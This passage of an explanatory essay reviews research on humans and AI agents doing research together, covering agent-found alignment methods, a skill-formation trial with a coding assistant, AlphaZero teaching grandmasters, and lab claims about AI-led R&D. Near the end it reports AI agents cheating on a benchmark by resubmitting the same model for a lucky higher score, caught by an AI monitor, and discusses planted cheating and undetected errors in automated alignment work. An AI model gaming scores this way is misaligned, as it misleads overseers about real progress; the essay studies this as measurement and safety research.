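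The Anthropic experiment gives less support to the idea that originality requires people. On two of the problems, an AI judge rated the agents' winning methods about as novel as the human ideas (39 against 36 out of 100 for sycophancy, and 42 against 41 for power seeking). When the agents had to meet a novelty requirement, their novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. In a separate audit, the more novel method did better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A researcher might rate novelty differently from an AI judge, but the human ideas had no obvious advantage in originality that the agents could have used.

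The agents also cost less, at about $4 an hour each in model use, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results. Their comparison doesn't include the last step, so it doesn't show how much a researcher could improve an agent's best method.

### Do people learn when an AI helps them?

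In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 software developers into two groups of 26. All of them used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks with Trio. One group could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

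The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15% of the maximum, although the paper reports 17%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, and if AI had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance only about once in a hundred trials. The biggest gap was in finding errors, a skill people need to check code written by AI. The developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how.

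The developers with AI weren't significantly faster on average. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. But they all finished the second task, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers who had AI by how they used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
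| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

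People who asked the assistant only about concepts scored far higher than those who handed everything over to it, and took only two and a half minutes longer. But the groups were very small, and people weren't randomly assigned to them. Those who asked about concepts may have been better or more interested learners to begin with. Only access to the assistant was randomized, so the study shows that access lowered scores overall, but not that changing how someone uses the assistant would raise their score.

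The experiment was also short. Shen and Tamkin told the developers to work as fast as they could and tested them straight afterwards, so the results don't show what happens over months of work. Such trials are hard to run. In the first two pilot studies, about 35% and 25% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

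Other trials suggest that whether people improve depends heavily on the AI's design. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some with a plain GPT-4 tutor. The tutor raised their practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. In another trial, with 968 participants, people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

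The students could get the tutor to do part of the exercise, while the people in the communication trial had to do the exercise themselves. This plausibly explains the opposite results, but the review warns that it isn't established. The researchers randomly assigned the tools but could only partly observe how much thinking people did with them.

Evidence from outside such trials is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares how successive cohorts practise a demanding skill. It finds that the style of practice changed in a way consistent with more use of AI, but acknowledges that this doesn't show AI caused the change.

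### What chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by self-play and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract chess concepts from the program that people didn't know and teach them to four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions.

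They first had to find candidate ideas inside the program:

1. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations from a position. The researchers compared the one it preferred with others it had judged to be worse.
2. They looked for a simple pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the preferred continuation. Such a pattern might represent a concept behind the plan.
3. They tested whether each concept was teachable. Another AI that didn't know the concept studied positions that illustrated it. If it then improved faster at similar positions, the concept passed.
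4. They kept only concepts that captured something found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.
5. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles with AlphaZero's moves as the solutions.

In one puzzle, White's queen and rook are well placed to attack the black king. Most players would capture with the rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and slowly regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

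The grandmasters first tried puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first ones. The earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that all four grandmasters improved. Their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

This result is remarkable because few people could teach these players anything new about chess. It is also a case of a machine's self-improvement later improving people, although nobody had worked with the machine while it was learning. But the study had only four participants, and because it compared each with their own earlier performance, getting used to this kind of puzzle may explain part of the gain. The study measured success by whether players agreed with AlphaZero, and didn't establish that they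 went on to win more games.

### Why did one group lose and the other gain?

Shen and Tamkin compared developers who had AI with others who learned without it, while Schut and colleagues compared grandmasters with their earlier selves. The developers had never used Trio, so even those with AI probably learned something about it. Their "loss" means they learned less than they would have without AI. The chess study didn't test whether the grandmasters would have learned as much from a human coach or from ordinary study.

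The teaching also differed. The grandmasters had to look for a move before they saw the answer, whereas the developers were told to finish quickly and could get the answer first, without having to understand it. Schut and colleagues also put much of their effort into selecting concepts that could be taught, while the coding assistant only responded to requests. The AI's strength seems to matter less than whether the person still has to think through the problem.

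Prior skill may also have helped the grandmasters, who could recognise an unfamiliar plan from a few examples. Among the developers, though, those with AI scored lower on average than those without it at every level of programming experience.

This is a problem for joint AI research done under time pressure. The developers who handed everything to the assistant finished fastest and were among those who learned least. A laboratory that rewards quick results may encourage researchers to work this way, even if a slightly slower approach would leave them better able to judge the AI's next proposal. Narayanan's advice to set time aside for learning fits this evidence, although neither study followed researchers doing their ordinary work.

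### Does the AI gain from the person's part?

An AI system can benefit from a person's help within a single project, as when Lackenby's suggestion turned a rejected proof into a correct one. But Google's system runs on standard Gemini models with no special training, so his correction went into the project's files and left the models unchanged for the next mathematician.

People's contributions make a lasting improvement to a model only if a developer trains the model on them. DeepSeek does something similar when it builds training environments from failures its employees submit, though this is closer to bug reporting than to joint research. Li and colleagues trained a model to work better with users, but they used another AI to simulate the users. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on records of joint research and another on the same amount of autonomous research, then compare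 their abilities. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

Another experiment gives some evidence of what an AI can achieve with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could write training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one used about 2,400 examples.

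The team measured the results with Petri, a tool in which an AI puts a model into difficult situations and looks for bad behaviour. The version that Sonnet trained scored 65%, and the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet's version came close with very little data, but the comparison favours it because Sonnet optimized for that audit, which covered only ten problems, while Anthropic's training had to prepare the model for everything its users might do. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the human contribution to alignment training an AI could replace.

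### Who leads the research inside the laboratories?

Published experiments lag behind what the leading companies do internally, and the companies' own figures are hard to check. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings.

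The rise is large enough that the way Anthropic works has probably changed. The exact percentage is less certain, because a model may be too generous or too harsh when it judges what another version of itself contributed. The share of work led by Claude also doesn't measure how good the work was, or how much longer people would have taken to do it.

In the same month, OpenAI announced in a post called "Research acceleration" that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. According to the news site Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The success of these tasks is therefore at least as much a result of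 joint work as of automation.

Claims that AI systems help with AI research can be hard to trace. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. The 81-page system card, a report on the models' abilities and risks, doesn't mention this contribution.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. This is compatible with AI leading so much of the work. Suppose Claude's 26% were a share of total research time, and Claude reduced the time for that part to zero. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would go 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to save half of all the time. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's figure may not be a share of time, and AI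 also speeds up work that people lead.

### The comparison that nobody has made

To find out whether joint research is faster or safer than autonomous research, someone would have to give the same research problems to people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The existing studies each cover part of this:

| Study | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | No | On other problems | Mathematicians steer the agents |
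| Kirgis and colleagues | The original papers serve as a reference | Yes | No |
| Chen, Wen and Kirchner | 30 ideas from 28 researchers, without feedback | Yes | Agents start from a person's idea |
| Li and colleagues | No | Yes | A person gives directions or advice |

The 60 runs by Chen, Wen and Kirchner come closest, with half starting from a human idea and half without one. But people contributed only at the beginning, and the problems already had scores. Lackenby contributed later, when he read a failed attempt and saw how to use it. A trial that allowed this kind of exchange might take days of an expert's time per problem, and it would need many problems to separate a real effect from luck. It would also have to test the researchers without AI some time afterwards, because good joint results could hide a loss of skill.

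Safety would be harder to measure than speed. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated alignment research could fail even if no AI sabotages it and the agents appear to find a solution. Much of this research involves questions without clear-cut answers, and people find such work hard to supervise. The results could therefore look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A team that misses such an error may go on to build the next system instead of stopping.

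If researchers counted only the errors that each team reported, a team that overlooked its mistakes would look safest. In the Anthropic experiment, an AI monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often agents resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. That count leaves out any cheating the monitor missed. To count what each team missed, a trial would need problems whose faults the organisers already knew, like the research records in which Li and colleagues planted cheating.
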